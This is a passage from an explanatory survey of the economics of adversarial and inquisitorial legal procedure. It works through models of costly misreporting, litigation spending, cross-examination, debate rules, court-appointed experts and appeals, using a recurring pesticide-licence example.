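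Emons and Fluet prove this pattern in general. If submissions are cheap and the arbiter starts out very uncertain, summoning both sides always has the lower total cost of errors and testimony. If the arbiter's beliefs follow a bell curve, "very uncertain" means a standard deviation above roughly four fifths of a lone party's full distortion. Otherwise, summoning both sides is better when accuracy matters very little or a great deal, and voluntary testimony is better in between. A higher submission cost can by itself make voluntary testimony the better choice. If the cost rose from $500 to $2,000 while misreporting stayed costly, voluntary testimony would cost about $5,100 on average and summoning both sides would cost $6,500.

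They also point out that a real judge need not use one rule for all cases. She could refuse to hear the parties on trivial matters, summon both on important ones, and let them decide whether to appear in the rest.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Distortion wastes money in these two models but rarely leads to a wrong award. Wrong decisions become more likely when the judge has to decide yes or no, such as whether to grant a licence. A small exaggeration can then win the whole case if the facts are close to the threshold, whereas in a dispute over an amount it brings only a small gain.

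In *Competition in Costly Talk*, Federico Vaccari studies two fully informed parties who want opposite answers from a judge. When the facts clearly favour one answer, both parties report the truth, because the losing side would have to misreport so much that winning would not be worth it. When the facts are close, each party sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates by an unpredictable amount, so the judge makes mistakes. In other equilibria she always decides correctly, but Vaccari finds that these are not robust and depend on questionable beliefs about unexpected reports.

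An earlier version of the paper compares this contest with an inquisitorial procedure, in which the judge relies on information of her own. For any finite cost of misreporting, she learns more under the inquisitorial procedure if she is likely enough to get information and that information is precise enough. Shin's result for hard evidence, by contrast, favoured relying on the parties.

The two results differ because of what fully informed parties can do. If their evidence is hard, one of them can always prove the right answer, and no investigator can improve on that. If they can misreport, some close cases stay unresolved even though both know the truth, and a good enough investigator can settle those cases. How good she must be depends on the falsification cost. When it is high, only a few such cases remain, and an investigator who often finds nothing could easily do worse than the parties.

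### When a second source helps

Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, use the same kind of contest to ask whether a decision maker who already hears from one biased source should add an opposing one. They have news outlets in mind, but the model applies equally well to the pesticide licence.

Suppose a score measures how strong the case for the licence is. The regulator should grant the licence if the score is above zero and refuse it if the score is below zero. Scores follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The manufacturer wants the licence unless the score is below −1, and the beekeepers oppose it unless the score is above 1. Misreporting the score reduces a party's payoff by the square of the distortion, in the units in which the parties value the decision.

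If only the manufacturer reports, he tells the truth about scores below −0.39 or above 0.39. For every score in between, he reports 0.39. The regulator knows that these cases average out at zero, so she is just willing to grant the licence, and she wrongly grants it whenever the score is between −0.39 and 0. Adding the beekeepers makes some of these claims fail, but it also causes some mistaken refusals. Working through the equilibrium, and then making misreporting four times as expensive for everyone, gives these results:

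| | Misreporting is cheap | Misreporting is costly |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that both sides always report truthfully | Beyond ±0.39 | Beyond ±0.22 |
| Wrong decisions with the manufacturer alone | 15% | 9% |
| Wrong decisions with both sides | 6% | 3% |

The second source removes almost two thirds of the mistakes in both columns, but it also adds to the waste. When misreporting is cheap, the two sides together spend about 50% more on it than the manufacturer did alone, and when it is costly, about 20% more.

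This example is symmetric, but the beekeepers' falsification cost also matters on its own. Sanesi and Vaccari prove that if it is high enough, adding the beekeepers always improves the regulator's decisions in this comparison, even if the manufacturer can still misreport at little cost. Beekeepers who can barely misreport cause few mistakes themselves, and they can still contradict the manufacturer. An association whose hive records go through an outside audit would therefore be a better opponent than an anonymous campaign. The theorem establishes that a high enough cost exists, but not how high it is in general.

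The comparison also depends on how sceptical the regulator is when she hears only one source. In the case where misreporting is cheap, suppose she refuses the licence unless the manufacturer reports a score of at least 1. If the true score is below zero, he would have to exaggerate by more than 1, which costs more than the licence is worth to him. If it is above zero, any exaggeration he needs is worth the cost. She therefore decides correctly every time using one biased source, and adding the beekeepers could only make her decisions worse.

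To keep this standard, she must refuse a manufacturer who reports 0.9. He could rationally report 0.9 for any true score from about −0.07 to 0.9, so she has to assume the score is near the bottom of that range. Sanesi and Vaccari rule such beliefs out. They require that a report many kinds of manufacturer use should not be suddenly more convincing than one just below it. If 0.99 is nearly as good as 1, he will report 0.99, and the standard gradually falls to 0.39. This restriction is plausible for a newspaper reader, but a regulator can publish a threshold and enforce it. An agency with a reputation for strictness may therefore need the beekeepers less than the theorem suggests.

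Better decisions also do not always raise the combined welfare of the decision maker and the two sources. Sanesi and Vaccari give an example in which the source in favour has a strong preference and the opposed source a weak one. When only the first source tries to persuade the decision maker, she makes some wrong decisions, but his gain from them exceeds the harm to the other two plus the cost of misreporting. Total welfare is then about 0.2 percent higher than if she always chose what was best for her. It is lower if the opposed source cares at least as strongly as the first. Total welfare here gives the manufacturer's profit the same weight as the beekeepers' losses.

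Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024) ran a laboratory experiment with a game of this kind, in which fully informed senders could misreport at a cost. Decision makers who heard two senders with conflicting interests got no more information than those who heard one.

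## The cost of the contest and unequal resources

Parties to a dispute spend money on lawyers, experts and laboratories as well as on distorting evidence. If each side's spending mostly offsets the other's, the judge may learn little even when the parties spend a great deal. Tullock (1975) raised this objection to adversarial procedure in *On the Efficient Organization of Trials* and returned to it repeatedly in later work.

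### Paying to mislead

*Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law* (Zywicki, 2007) quotes a version of the argument in which each party to an American case provides 45 percent of the resources and the government provides the other 10 percent. One of the parties is in the wrong, so 45 percent of the resources go towards getting the wrong answer. Tullock supposes that in a European court the government provides 90 percent and each party 5 percent, so only 5 percent goes towards the wrong answer. He expects such a court to be right more often.

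Tullock chose these percentages for illustration, and he admitted that his confidence in the accuracy of European courts was not based on real data. A share of spending also does not measure the probability of error. If evidence cannot be fabricated, a manufacturer whose pesticide kills bees can pay for ten more trials and still have no proof that the product is safe. The party in the wrong may also sincerely believe its case and spend its money on a misdirected search for the truth.

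His other complaint, about waste, applies even if nobody lies. When one side spends money to improve its chances, it worsens the other side's by the same amount and ignores that harm. Tullock compared litigation to an arms race and to lobbying, and expected its total cost to approach the amount in dispute. That cost included the time of jurors and witnesses, such as company executives whom the other side's lawyers can question for hours without paying them. He also counted the talents of the lawyers, who could have been doing something useful instead.

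An inquisitorial judge has to sit through all the evidence she asks for, so Tullock thought she would stop when more of it was no longer worth the trouble. But Zywicki points out that she does the work of searching, while other people suffer most of the harm from her mistakes. She may therefore stop too early.

### Posner's reply

*On the Efficient Organization of Trials* (Ordover and Weitzman, 1977), an early comment on Tullock's article, opens with a quotation that calls the opposing party "indispensable in the judicial process", because a judge sees the whole truth most easily when she can compare two opposing claims. Posner, a federal appeals judge, gives an economic reason for relying on the parties. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a judge has found the facts correctly, so it is hard to reward her for a careful search or criticise her for a lazy one. Trial lawyers, by contrast, earn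 their living by winning, so they have a strong reason to look for evidence and for flaws in the other side's case.

He adds that the parties spend more when the stakes are high and when the case is close, and that extra evidence is usually most valuable to society in the same cases. The match is only rough, since two companies may spend heavily on a dispute over a statute that the legislature has since repealed, even though the right answer may no longer matter to anyone else.

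Experience can weaken a judge's incentives further. In an example from Posner, a judge who has seen many similar trials starts a new one thinking that guilt is 100 times as likely as innocence. Evidence that favours innocence by eight to one only lowers the odds of guilt to 12.5 to 1, so she has little reason to pay attention to it. Once the parties realise this, they have little reason to produce it. Her confidence came from earlier trials in which parties did produce evidence, so it becomes less justified as parties stop doing so.

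Posner also considers the kind of waste that worried Tullock, in which one party pays for evidence that raises its chance of winning by one percentage point and the other pays the same amount to cancel it out. He finds this somewhat unrealistic, because the first party can foresee the reply, and both would gain from agreeing to leave the evidence out. Such agreements are common, and American courts normally enforce them. But without an agreement, foresight doesn't prevent the waste, because a party that holds back is less likely to win if the other doesn't.

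Posner gives a better answer elsewhere in the article, where he argues that the two sides' spending can inform the judge even if its effects cancel out on average. If both sides cut their spending in the same proportion, the expected outcome may stay the same, but the judge has less information and luck plays a larger part in the actual outcome.

A fair comparison of costs must also include judges. By Posner's figures, the United States has about 55 lawyers for every judge, compared with about six in France and seven in Germany. If American courts took over the search for evidence, they would need many more judges, and taxpayers would pay for them.

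Posner later became less enthusiastic. In an interview reproduced in *Posner On Searching Beyond The Record* (Blackman, 2014), he calls the adversary system "overrated", though he does not want to replace it with the inquisitorial one. He says briefs and oral arguments very often fail to answer the questions he thinks important, so he looks for the answers himself, often on the internet. His complaint is nearly the opposite of Tullock's, since the parties have spent their money and still not told him what he needs to know.

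### A contest over a fixed stake

Parisi (2002), in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*, models a procedure in which the judge's own inquiry settles part of the case and the parties' spending settles the rest. In the simplest version, the beekeepers and the manufacturer are fighting over a stake V, and w is the weight of the judge's inquiry. The parties divide the remaining (1−w)V in proportion to what they spend. If the beekeepers spend b and the manufacturer spends m, the beekeepers' net gain from this part of the case is

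(1−w)V × b/(b+m) − b

They keep spending until the last dollar brings in one dollar, which happens when (1−w)V × m/(b+m)² equals 1. The manufacturer's condition is the same with b and m exchanged. Both conditions can hold only if the two sides spend the same amount, which is (1−w)V/4 each.

Suppose V is $100,000. If the judge makes no inquiry of her own, each side spends $25,000. They then split the award equally, as they would have if each had spent one dollar, and their combined spending uses up half its value. Neither side gains by cutting its spending alone. If the beekeepers cut theirs to $10,000 and the manufacturer doesn't, they save $15,000 but lose about $21,400 of the award. If the judge's inquiry has a weight of 0.6, each side spends only $10,000, and the total falls from $50,000 to $20,000.

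The waste grows with the number of rivals. If N parties each claim the same award for themselves, together they spend (N−1)/N of the contested part, or three quarters when there are four. Beekeepers who sue jointly and coordinate well count as one party. But if each hopes the others will pay, they may spend too little.

Parisi compares litigation to the advertising of two rival brands, most of which presumably cancels out. But the simple contest model builds in much of this waste by assuming that the division depends only on spending, not on who is right. Posner argues that the party with the stronger case can usually find favourable evidence more cheaply. Suppose the beekeepers are in the right and get twice as much evidence for each dollar as the manufacturer. If the judge makes no inquiry, they now win two thirds of the award, and the total bill falls to about $44,000. The outcome is closer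 to the truth, but the process is still very expensive.

### How much the judge should find out herself

Giving the judge's inquiry more weight saves money but discourages the parties from searching. Parisi therefore looks for the weight that maximises the value of accurate decisions minus everything the parties and the judge spend.

This example of the trade-off leaves out the judge's own findings and costs and measures everything in thousands of dollars. If a total of T spent by the parties produces evidence worth 8√T to society, the best total is 16. The parties spend 50 if left to themselves, so a weight of 0.68 would be ideal. If the evidence is worth twice as much, the best total is 64, and the parties spend too little even when the judge does nothing. Whether a large bill is wasteful therefore depends on how much a correct decision is worth to people outside the case, such as other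 beekeepers and the manufacturers of other pesticides.

In Parisi's full model, the judge puts in more effort when her inquiry carries more weight. If the parties search too much and she searches too little, raising that weight corrects both problems. Parisi concludes that neither a purely adversarial nor a purely inquisitorial procedure is likely to be best, which may help explain why the two legal traditions have been moving towards mixtures.

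The best balance between the judge's search and the parties' varies with the case. Parisi would rely more on the judge when courts investigate efficiently, when private investigation is expensive, or when many rivals want the same award. He would rely on her less when strict rules of evidence already discourage the parties from spending. In prominent cases he leans towards the parties, because mistakes there affect more people, but this depends on publicity raising the value of the parties' search about as much as the judge's. By similar reasoning he favours adversarial procedure in criminal trials, where convicting an innocent person is especially bad. He notes that Continental countries instead give the parties more control in civil cases than in criminal ones.

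These recommendations assume that the judge searches as hard as is best for society, which Posner doubts. Parisi acknowledges that if judges act in their own interest or lack information, there may be no weight that gets the right effort from everyone.

A judge can also reduce spending by telling the parties what she still needs to know. Continental civil cases usually proceed through several hearings, so the judge can say early which facts are already clear, and the parties need not pay for more evidence on them. In a common-law case, a party often cannot use evidence it did not gather and disclose before trial, so lawyers collect much more than they use.

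### What litigants spend in a laboratory

An experiment with 234 students in Lausanne tested a similar contest. In each round, one participant played a doctor and another a patient. The doctor could take care, at a random cost of 20 to 90 points. A careless doctor harmed the patient 50 percent of the time, and a careful one 10 percent. A harmed patient sued for 100 points, and both sides then chose how much to spend. The side in the right, either a careful doctor or the patient of a careless one, had a head start that represented the judge's own inquiry. The head start was 20 points in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial version. The side with the most points, counting spending and any head start, won. Each side paid its own costs, whoever won. In some rounds, the two sides could try to settle before the contest.

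| | Adversarial | Inquisitorial |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted spending per person | 40 | 15 |
| Actual spending when they could not settle | 53.1 | 40.6 |
| Actual spending after settlement failed | 74.6 | 50.9 |
| Disputes settled, when possible | 51.0% | 43.5% |
| Careful doctors when they could not settle | 44.6% | 56.0% |
| Careful doctors when they could settle | 50.2% | 56.8% |

In the adversarial version without settlement, the two sides together spent about 106 points competing for 100. When they had tried to settle and failed, they spent almost 150. The failure may have angered them, or the people who failed to settle may have been the most stubborn. People in laboratory contests often spend more than theory predicts.

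An expensive trial gives both sides more to gain by settling, which may be why they settled more often in the adversarial version. The extra settlements offset only part of the difference in cost. If we count settled disputes as costing nothing, the average dispute still cost about 73 points in the adversarial version and 58 in the inquisitorial one. Careful doctors who settled paid an average of 58.1 points in the adversarial version and 37.6 in the inquisitorial one, even though they had done nothing wrong.

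The evidence on deterrence is weaker. More doctors took care in the inquisitorial version, but when settlement was possible, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The overall effect was also no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for the cost of care.

Careful doctors won more often in the inquisitorial version, but the design largely guarantees this. The simulated judge always favours the side in the right, makes no mistakes and costs nothing, while the participants' spending buys no evidence. The experiment therefore supports Tullock and Parisi on how people behave in a contest, but it cannot show whether a real judge's inquiry would find more truth than the parties would.

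### When one side has less to spend

So far both sides could spend as much as they wanted. Suppose the beekeepers have only $4,000 for a case worth $100,000, and the judge makes no inquiry. The manufacturer's best reply is to spend $16,000, and the beekeepers get 20 percent of the award. The two sides spend $20,000 in total instead of $50,000, which would be a great improvement if only waste mattered.

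A judge who investigates gives the beekeepers some protection. If her inquiry has a weight of 0.6 and supports an even division, they receive $30,000 from her part of the case and about $12,600 from the contested part. They would still do better with more money, but they are much better off than with $20,000.

Wealth can also make evidence cheaper to produce. If the manufacturer has its own laboratory and gets twice as much evidence per dollar as it otherwise would, this cancels the beekeepers' advantage from being in the right, and the two sides divide the award equally. They also spend equal amounts, so comparing their legal bills would not reveal the manufacturer's advantage.

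This problem leads Demougin and Deffains to qualify their finding that adversarial procedure is the cheaper way to reach a given level of justice. The lower cost doesn't help a defendant who still can't afford a proper investigation. They warn that the result may be an inefficient level of justice, a higher social cost and large inequalities. State control of the spending could prevent this, though Zywicki notes that taxpayers set a judge's budget somewhat arbitrarily. A legal system in which some litigants can't spend enough can also be one in which others spend too much, which is Parisi's worry.

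### A lottery for lawyers in Philadelphia

How much a lawyer matters is usually hard to measure, because good lawyers and rich clients can choose whom they work with. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, avoided this problem by studying Philadelphia, where about 95 percent of murder defendants cannot afford a lawyer. Since April 1993, the court has assigned every fifth such defendant to the public defenders, who work for a nonprofit organisation, and the rest to private lawyers whom judges appoint. Anderson and Heaton studied 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

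Many defendants later changed lawyers, for example because of a conflict of interest. By the formal arraignment, public defenders represented 59.2 percent of those originally assigned to them and 15.5 percent of those assigned to appointed lawyers. Anderson and Heaton compared defendants by their original assignment to keep the benefit of randomization. Of those assigned to public defenders, 19.5 percent received life sentences, compared with 26.2 percent of those assigned to appointed lawyers. The assignment determined the type of lawyer for only about 44 percent of defendants. The gap of 6.7 percentage points therefore implies that, for these defendants, having a public defender reduced the chance of a life sentence by about 15 points.

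After adjusting for differences in the defendants and their cases, they estimate that public defenders reduced the chance of a life sentence by 62 percent and the expected time in prison by 24 percent, or 2.6 years. The estimated 19 percent fall in the chance of a murder conviction is less secure, because without the adjustments it is less than half as large and could be due to chance. About 80 percent of defendants in both groups were convicted of at least one charge, with no clear difference between the groups. Death sentences were too rare to compare.

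The public defenders' clients were also 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty. Anderson and Heaton suggest that these defendants often accepted a lesser charge and so avoided a life sentence, while clients of appointed lawyers went to trial and lost. Much of the difference may therefore come from better advice and bargaining rather than from better evidence in court. We also cannot tell from the study which sentences were right. But similar defendants received very different punishments depending on their place in a queue, so the punishments cannot have depended only on the facts of the case.

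Appointed lawyers and public defenders worked under different conditions. An appointed lawyer received $1,333 for preparation if the case ended before trial and $2,000 if it went to trial, however long the preparation took, plus up to $400 for each further day in court. Appointed lawyers had to ask a judge for money to hire experts. The judge who appointed them might prefer lawyers who finished quickly, since the money for the defence came from the court's own budget. The public defenders had salaries, worked in pairs with investigators, and had some money of their own for experts. American lawyers in federal death penalty trials spend an average of 1,889 hours on a case, which at Philadelphia's rates would have paid just over $2 an hour.

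These results fit the argument that an adversarial procedure works badly when one side can't afford to search. They fit less well with Posner's emphasis on paying for success, because neither kind of lawyer earned more by winning and those on fixed salaries did better. The public defenders had more resources, better teamwork and greater independence from judges, and the study cannot separate the effects of these advantages. It also lacks figures for the public defenders' cost per case, so it cannot show whether they achieved their results cheaply. Anderson and Heaton cite Radha Iyengar's finding that public defenders reduced expected sentences by 16 percent in federal courts, where appointed lawyers are paid by the hour. That is about half the 31 percent reduction in average sentences in Philadelphia.

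Parisi thinks there are cheaper and more neutral ways to get poor litigants proper representation than giving judges a larger role in their cases. In 2012, Philadelphia raised the fee for the lead lawyer in a death penalty case to a flat $10,000, whether or not the case went to trial. Lawyers no longer earned more by going to trial, but they still earned nothing for extra preparation.

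## Cross-examination, rebuttal and neutral experts

Even if the poorer side is given money for a better lawyer, either side can still hide what it finds. Courts therefore let each side question the other's witnesses, reply to its arguments and appeal the decision, and judges can appoint their own experts. These measures can reveal evidence that one side would have hidden, but they also change how hard both sides search for evidence.

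### Questioning the other side's witness

The American legal scholar John Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". He also warned that a lawyer can use it to make the truth look false. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) presents a model in which it can have either effect.

Suppose the beekeepers sue the manufacturer, and the judge starts with even odds that the pesticide killed their bees. There is always a field report, which is correct 70 percent of the time. Half the time there is also a conclusive laboratory analysis, but the judge doesn't know whether one exists. A party whose search succeeds finds all the existing evidence and may hide any of it. The beekeepers bear the burden of proof.

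Beekeepers who find a favourable report and a damaging analysis will show only the report. If the manufacturer has also found the analysis, it shows the analysis to the judge and wins. Otherwise the judge sees a favourable report and hears nothing from the other side. In Fluet and Lanzi's numerical example, she thinks there is a 13 percent chance that the beekeepers are hiding a damaging analysis. Even allowing for that, she puts the chance that the pesticide killed the bees at 61 percent, so she finds for the beekeepers.

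Cross-examination lets the manufacturer's lawyer question the beekeepers' witness to suggest that they have held something back. The answers provide some evidence, but not proof, because some honest witnesses look evasive and some dishonest ones seem credible. The lawyer wants the witness to fail as often as possible, so he sets the harshness of his questions so that a failure lowers the judge's belief to just 50 percent, at which point the beekeepers lose. In the example, about half the witnesses he questions fail, and 71 percent of those who fail had hidden nothing.

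Questioning of this kind does not make the judge more accurate. When the witness fails, the judge thinks each side equally likely to be right, so ruling for the manufacturer is correct no more often than ruling for the beekeepers would have been. The questioning only shifts some of her mistakes from the beekeepers' favour to the manufacturer's. Both sides also search less, because the beekeepers' evidence is now less likely to win them the case and the manufacturer can attack a witness instead of looking for the analysis.

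| | Beekeepers' search succeeds | Manufacturer's search succeeds | Honest witnesses who fail | Dishonest witnesses who fail | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 86% | 50% | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 79% | 31% | 44% | 85% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and redirect | 84% | 41% | 5% | 55% | 77.4% |

Redirect examination, in which the witness's own side asks further questions, repairs much of the damage. A skilled cross-examiner stops before the question that would let the witness explain, but the beekeepers' lawyer can now ask it. The cross-examiner expects this and replaces harsh questions, whose effect the other lawyer could undo, with questions that mostly catch witnesses who did hide something. Only about 12 percent of witnesses now fail, and two thirds of those who fail are dishonest.

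Fluet and Lanzi show that the judge learns as much from the two lawyers' questioning as she would from examining the witness herself with access to the same questions. Questioning by the court could therefore replace redirect. They mention a proposal of this kind for American campus hearings on sexual assault, under which the accused would submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would choose among them.

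In the model, cross-examination without redirect either makes decisions worse or has no effect on them. With redirect, it can make them better or worse, because the beekeepers still search less than they would if nobody could question them. In a second numerical example, where it is easier to make a witness look dishonest, accuracy falls from 76.8 to 76.0 percent even with redirect. The two sides also spend about a fifth less on searching, so a court that cares about cost as well as accuracy might still allow cross-examination. These conclusions hold even if lawyers refuse to attack witnesses they know to be honest, but they depend on the judge knowing how often honest witnesses stumble. If she took every stumble as proof of dishonesty, the cross-examiner could get away with much harsher questions.

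### When the judge can hear only a few arguments

A judge may also have too little time to hear everything the parties could prove. Glazer and Rubinstein's *Debates and Decisions* (2001) examines how she should interpret a reply when each side can make only one argument.

Suppose the regulator wants to license the pesticide if it was safe for bees at three or more of five test sites. Both sides know all five results, and each site was equally likely to show safety or harm. The manufacturer proves that the pesticide was safe at one site, and the beekeepers reply by proving harm at another. If the regulator takes these two results at face value, she learns almost nothing, because each side can nearly always find one site that supports its case. She would decide wrongly in 15 of the 32 possible combinations of results.

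Glazer and Rubinstein find a rule that reduces this to three, the fewest possible with one argument from each side:

| Site the manufacturer shows | Replies that win for the beekeepers | Replies that lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3, 4 or 5 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 1 or 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1, 2 or 5 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | 1 or 3 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | 2 or 3 |

If the pesticide was safe at sites 2, 3 and 5, the manufacturer can show site 2 and rightly get its licence, because the beekeepers would need to show harm at site 3 or 5 and harm occurred only at 1 and 4. If the pesticide was safe only at sites 2 and 5, the beekeepers can answer site 2 with site 3, and site 5 with site 1 or 4, so the manufacturer loses whichever site it shows. The rule gives the wrong result in three cases: the manufacturer wins with only two safe sites if they are 1 and 2 or 3 and 4, and loses with three if they are 1, 3 and 5.

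The rule works because a weak reply implies that the beekeepers had no stronger one. If the manufacturer shows site 1 and the beekeepers answer with site 3, they have in effect conceded that site 2 was safe. The regulator then knows of two safe sites and one harmful one, which makes it 75 percent likely that most sites were safe. She would therefore want to rule for the manufacturer even if the rule did not require it. Site 1 is not stronger evidence than site 3, however, because the manufacturer would also have won if it had opened with site 3 and the beekeepers had answered with site 1. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains a pair of arguments like this, neither of which is a winning reply to the other.

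People seem to judge replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students in Tel Aviv to imagine a dispute over which of two television channels was better. The opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and the students could answer with a report on Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69 percent thought Wednesday's was the better answer, although it was no more relevant than Thursday's. Their paper *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* reports another survey, in which a friend praises the musician on the far left of a band. About 66 percent of students preferred to criticise the musician next to him rather than the one fourth from the left.

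The opponent adds little accuracy here. If the regulator hears only the manufacturer and lets it prove two sites, she can require that both come from sites 1 to 3 or both from sites 4 and 5, and she makes four mistakes in 32. That is only one more than under the best rule for replies. If the two sides have to speak at the same time, she makes at least five. The best rule for replies is also hard to explain. When a rule may only sort the sites into two groups, such as "Far East" and "elsewhere", the best one for replies leads to seven mistakes, while the rule for a single speaker still leads to four.

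An opponent is much more useful if the manufacturer is allowed to make claims without proving them. Suppose the manufacturer names three sites where it says the pesticide was safe, and the beekeepers win only if they prove harm at one of the three. The regulator then never makes a mistake, and she never has to examine more than one piece of proof. This works only if the beekeepers know the results. Otherwise, the manufacturer could name a site where the pesticide did harm and hope that nobody had checked it.

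The parties in Glazer and Rubinstein's model know everything from the start, so the model cannot show how the rule affects their search for evidence. The rule would probably encourage them to search widely. If the regulator took arguments at face value, a party would need only one site that supported its case. Under the rule, beekeepers may need evidence of harm at site 2 on one occasion and site 4 on another, so they have reason to examine every site.

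### Measuring how much each side has to choose from

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) uses a similar idea to find out which side has more evidence. In the paper's example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have mostly coincided with rising or falling productivity. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one side and 8 support the other, but he doesn't know which is which. He has time to check four examples from each of two opposing economists. Both can supply four, so he can't tell which side has more evidence by counting them.

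He can learn something by making the economists' task harder in an arbitrary way. For instance, he might say that examples from countries with seven-letter names will impress him more. The length of a country's name has no bearing on wages, but an economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some that qualify than one with fewer.

In a more systematic version, he ranks every possible set of four examples at random, listing each set once for each economist, and publishes the ranking in advance. Whoever presents the higher-ranked set wins. An economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets of four, while one with 8 can form only 70. The economist with fewer examples has the highest-ranked set 70 times in 36,030, or about 0.2 percent of the time. Asking each for a single example would raise the error rate to 8 in 40, or 20 percent. When each economist also knows which examples the other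 has, a more elaborate random rule picks the right economist at least 99.99 percent of the time.

No politician could publish a ranking of this size by hand, since 200 possible historical episodes give about 65 million sets for each economist. Finding the best rule is also hard in general. Even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so a fast method for every case is unlikely. Heckett and Conitzer connect their work to debates between AI systems, where only experiments can show whether rebuttals help the judge in practice.

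More seriously, the rule rewards quantity. Eight careful studies would lose to 32 poor ones unless the politician could reject the poor ones when he checked them. If the economists had to search for their examples, the rule would give them a reason to keep looking after finding four. But the side with more money could then search longer and win even if history contained as many examples for one side as for the other.

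### An expert who works for the judge

American federal judges can appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, but Sidak (2013) writes in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* that they rarely do. Sidak had recently served as an expert on damages for Posner, the judge who complained that the parties' arguments often failed to answer his questions.

Supporters of court-appointed experts usually worry that the parties' own experts are biased, but the two sides' experts may also differ in standing. *Expert Asymmetry* finds that, in a decade of securities class actions, experts worked almost exclusively for either plaintiffs or defendants. Defence experts had more prestigious affiliations and charged at least 36 percent more per hour. The study treats this gap as a reason to use more court-appointed experts.

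The drawback of court-appointed experts is that the parties may respond by providing less evidence. Kim and Koh's *Court-Appointed Experts and Accuracy in Adversarial Litigation* (2018) finds this effect in a theoretical model, although the judge still gets more information overall and makes fewer mistakes. Kim's *Centralized vs. Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony* (2015) finds that the same amount of advice leads to more accurate decisions when it comes from the court's own expert, but that a litigant is sometimes willing to pay for an expert when the judge considers one too expensive.

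How much the judge gains depends on how strongly the parties respond. Suppose again that half of all pesticides are safe, and that the regulator refuses a licence unless someone proves safety. If a pesticide is safe, an expert hired by the manufacturer has an 80 percent chance of proving it. Hiring the expert therefore raises the manufacturer's chance of a licence by 40 percentage points. If the expert costs a fifth of what the licence is worth, the manufacturer will hire one.

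Now the regulator appoints an expert of her own, who sometimes learns the truth and always reports it. The manufacturer's expert then makes a difference only when hers finds nothing:

| Chance that her expert learns the truth | Gain to the manufacturer from hiring its own | Does it hire? | Her error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No court expert | 40 points | Yes | 10% |
| 40% | 24 points | Yes | 6% |
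| 60% | 16 points | No | 20% |
| 80% | 8 points | No | 10% |
| 90% | 4 points | No | 5% |

A mediocre court expert improves the judge's decisions, but a better one makes them worse unless he succeeds more than 80 percent of the time, which is enough to make up for the evidence she loses. The example is deliberately harsh, since the manufacturer either hires an expert or does nothing, and nobody else searches. But it shows that a judge can't estimate the value of a neutral expert by adding his findings to what the parties provide now.

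Shin's model favours relying on the parties, but he still saw a role for court-appointed experts in scientific disputes. Iossa and Palumbo quote his reasoning that almost any scientific work has some fault, and it takes training to tell whether the fault matters. An expert who only interprets the parties' evidence would probably do less to discourage the parties from searching for evidence than one who does his own research, because he would have nothing to interpret unless they provided it.

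### Appealing against the judge

Appeals protect the parties from a biased judge. Iossa and Palumbo conclude that a judge with wide discretion should get her evidence from the parties, but this conclusion depends on how often the losing side appeals and how often a biased judge risks an appeal.

Suppose again that each search finds proof 40 percent of the time. The judge then sees no proof in 36 percent of cases when an honest investigator searches, and in 60 percent when the parties do. She can still work out the right answer from the hearing, but one judge in four is biased and gains by deciding wrongly. An appeal reveals any proof that someone hid the first time, but no new proof.

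When the investigator finds nothing, a biased judge can decide wrongly without risk, because an appeal would uncover nothing. The decision is therefore wrong in 9 percent of all cases.

If the parties search instead, a biased judge has more opportunities to abuse her position. But in two fifths of the cases where she sees no proof, one side is hiding proof that the other is right, and she doesn't know which cases they are. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a party, an appeal costs 5, and a biased judge gains 10 from a wrong decision that stands but loses 30 if an appeal overturns it. She would never decide wrongly if losing parties always appealed, which would make appeals a waste of money, and she would always do so if they never appealed. In equilibrium, a losing party who found no proof appeals about 62 percent of the time, and a biased judge abuses her position in about 32 percent of the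 cases where she could. After appeals, only 3.6 percent of decisions are wrong.

If biased judges become more common, each one misbehaves less often, because losing parties would otherwise gain by appealing every time. The share of wrong decisions therefore stays at 3.6 percent with the parties, but with the investigator it rises in proportion to the number of biased judges. The investigator is more accurate only if fewer than about one judge in ten is biased. The parties' advantage also depends on cheap appeals. The share of wrong decisions would be 7.5 percent if an appeal cost 10 instead of 5.

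The judge in this model already knows the right answer, so the model covers bias but not carelessness. A careless judge would face the same risk of reversal, though, which might give her a reason to read the file. The model also fixes each party's chance of finding proof, so it leaves open whether the prospect of an appeal makes parties search harder or wait for the first decision before spending money.

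Iossa and Palumbo conclude that punishing a party caught hiding evidence never improves the outcome, as long as appeals are cheap enough for parties to use them. If the parties hid less, an appeal would be less likely to uncover anything, so a biased judge would have less to fear from one. An investigator who hid just as much evidence would not provide the same protection against bias. A losing party knows that anything his opponent is hiding would help him, but an investigator might be hiding proof that the decision was right.

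## Laboratory experiments on adversarial and inquisitorial procedure

In the early 1970s, a group at the University of North Carolina led by Thibaut and Walker measured whether advocates search harder for evidence than neutral investigators. The group had already run two studies of decision-makers, one on whether adversarial presentation counteracts their bias and one on the order in which the sides speak. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) studied the people who supply decision-makers with evidence.

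### Who searches harder

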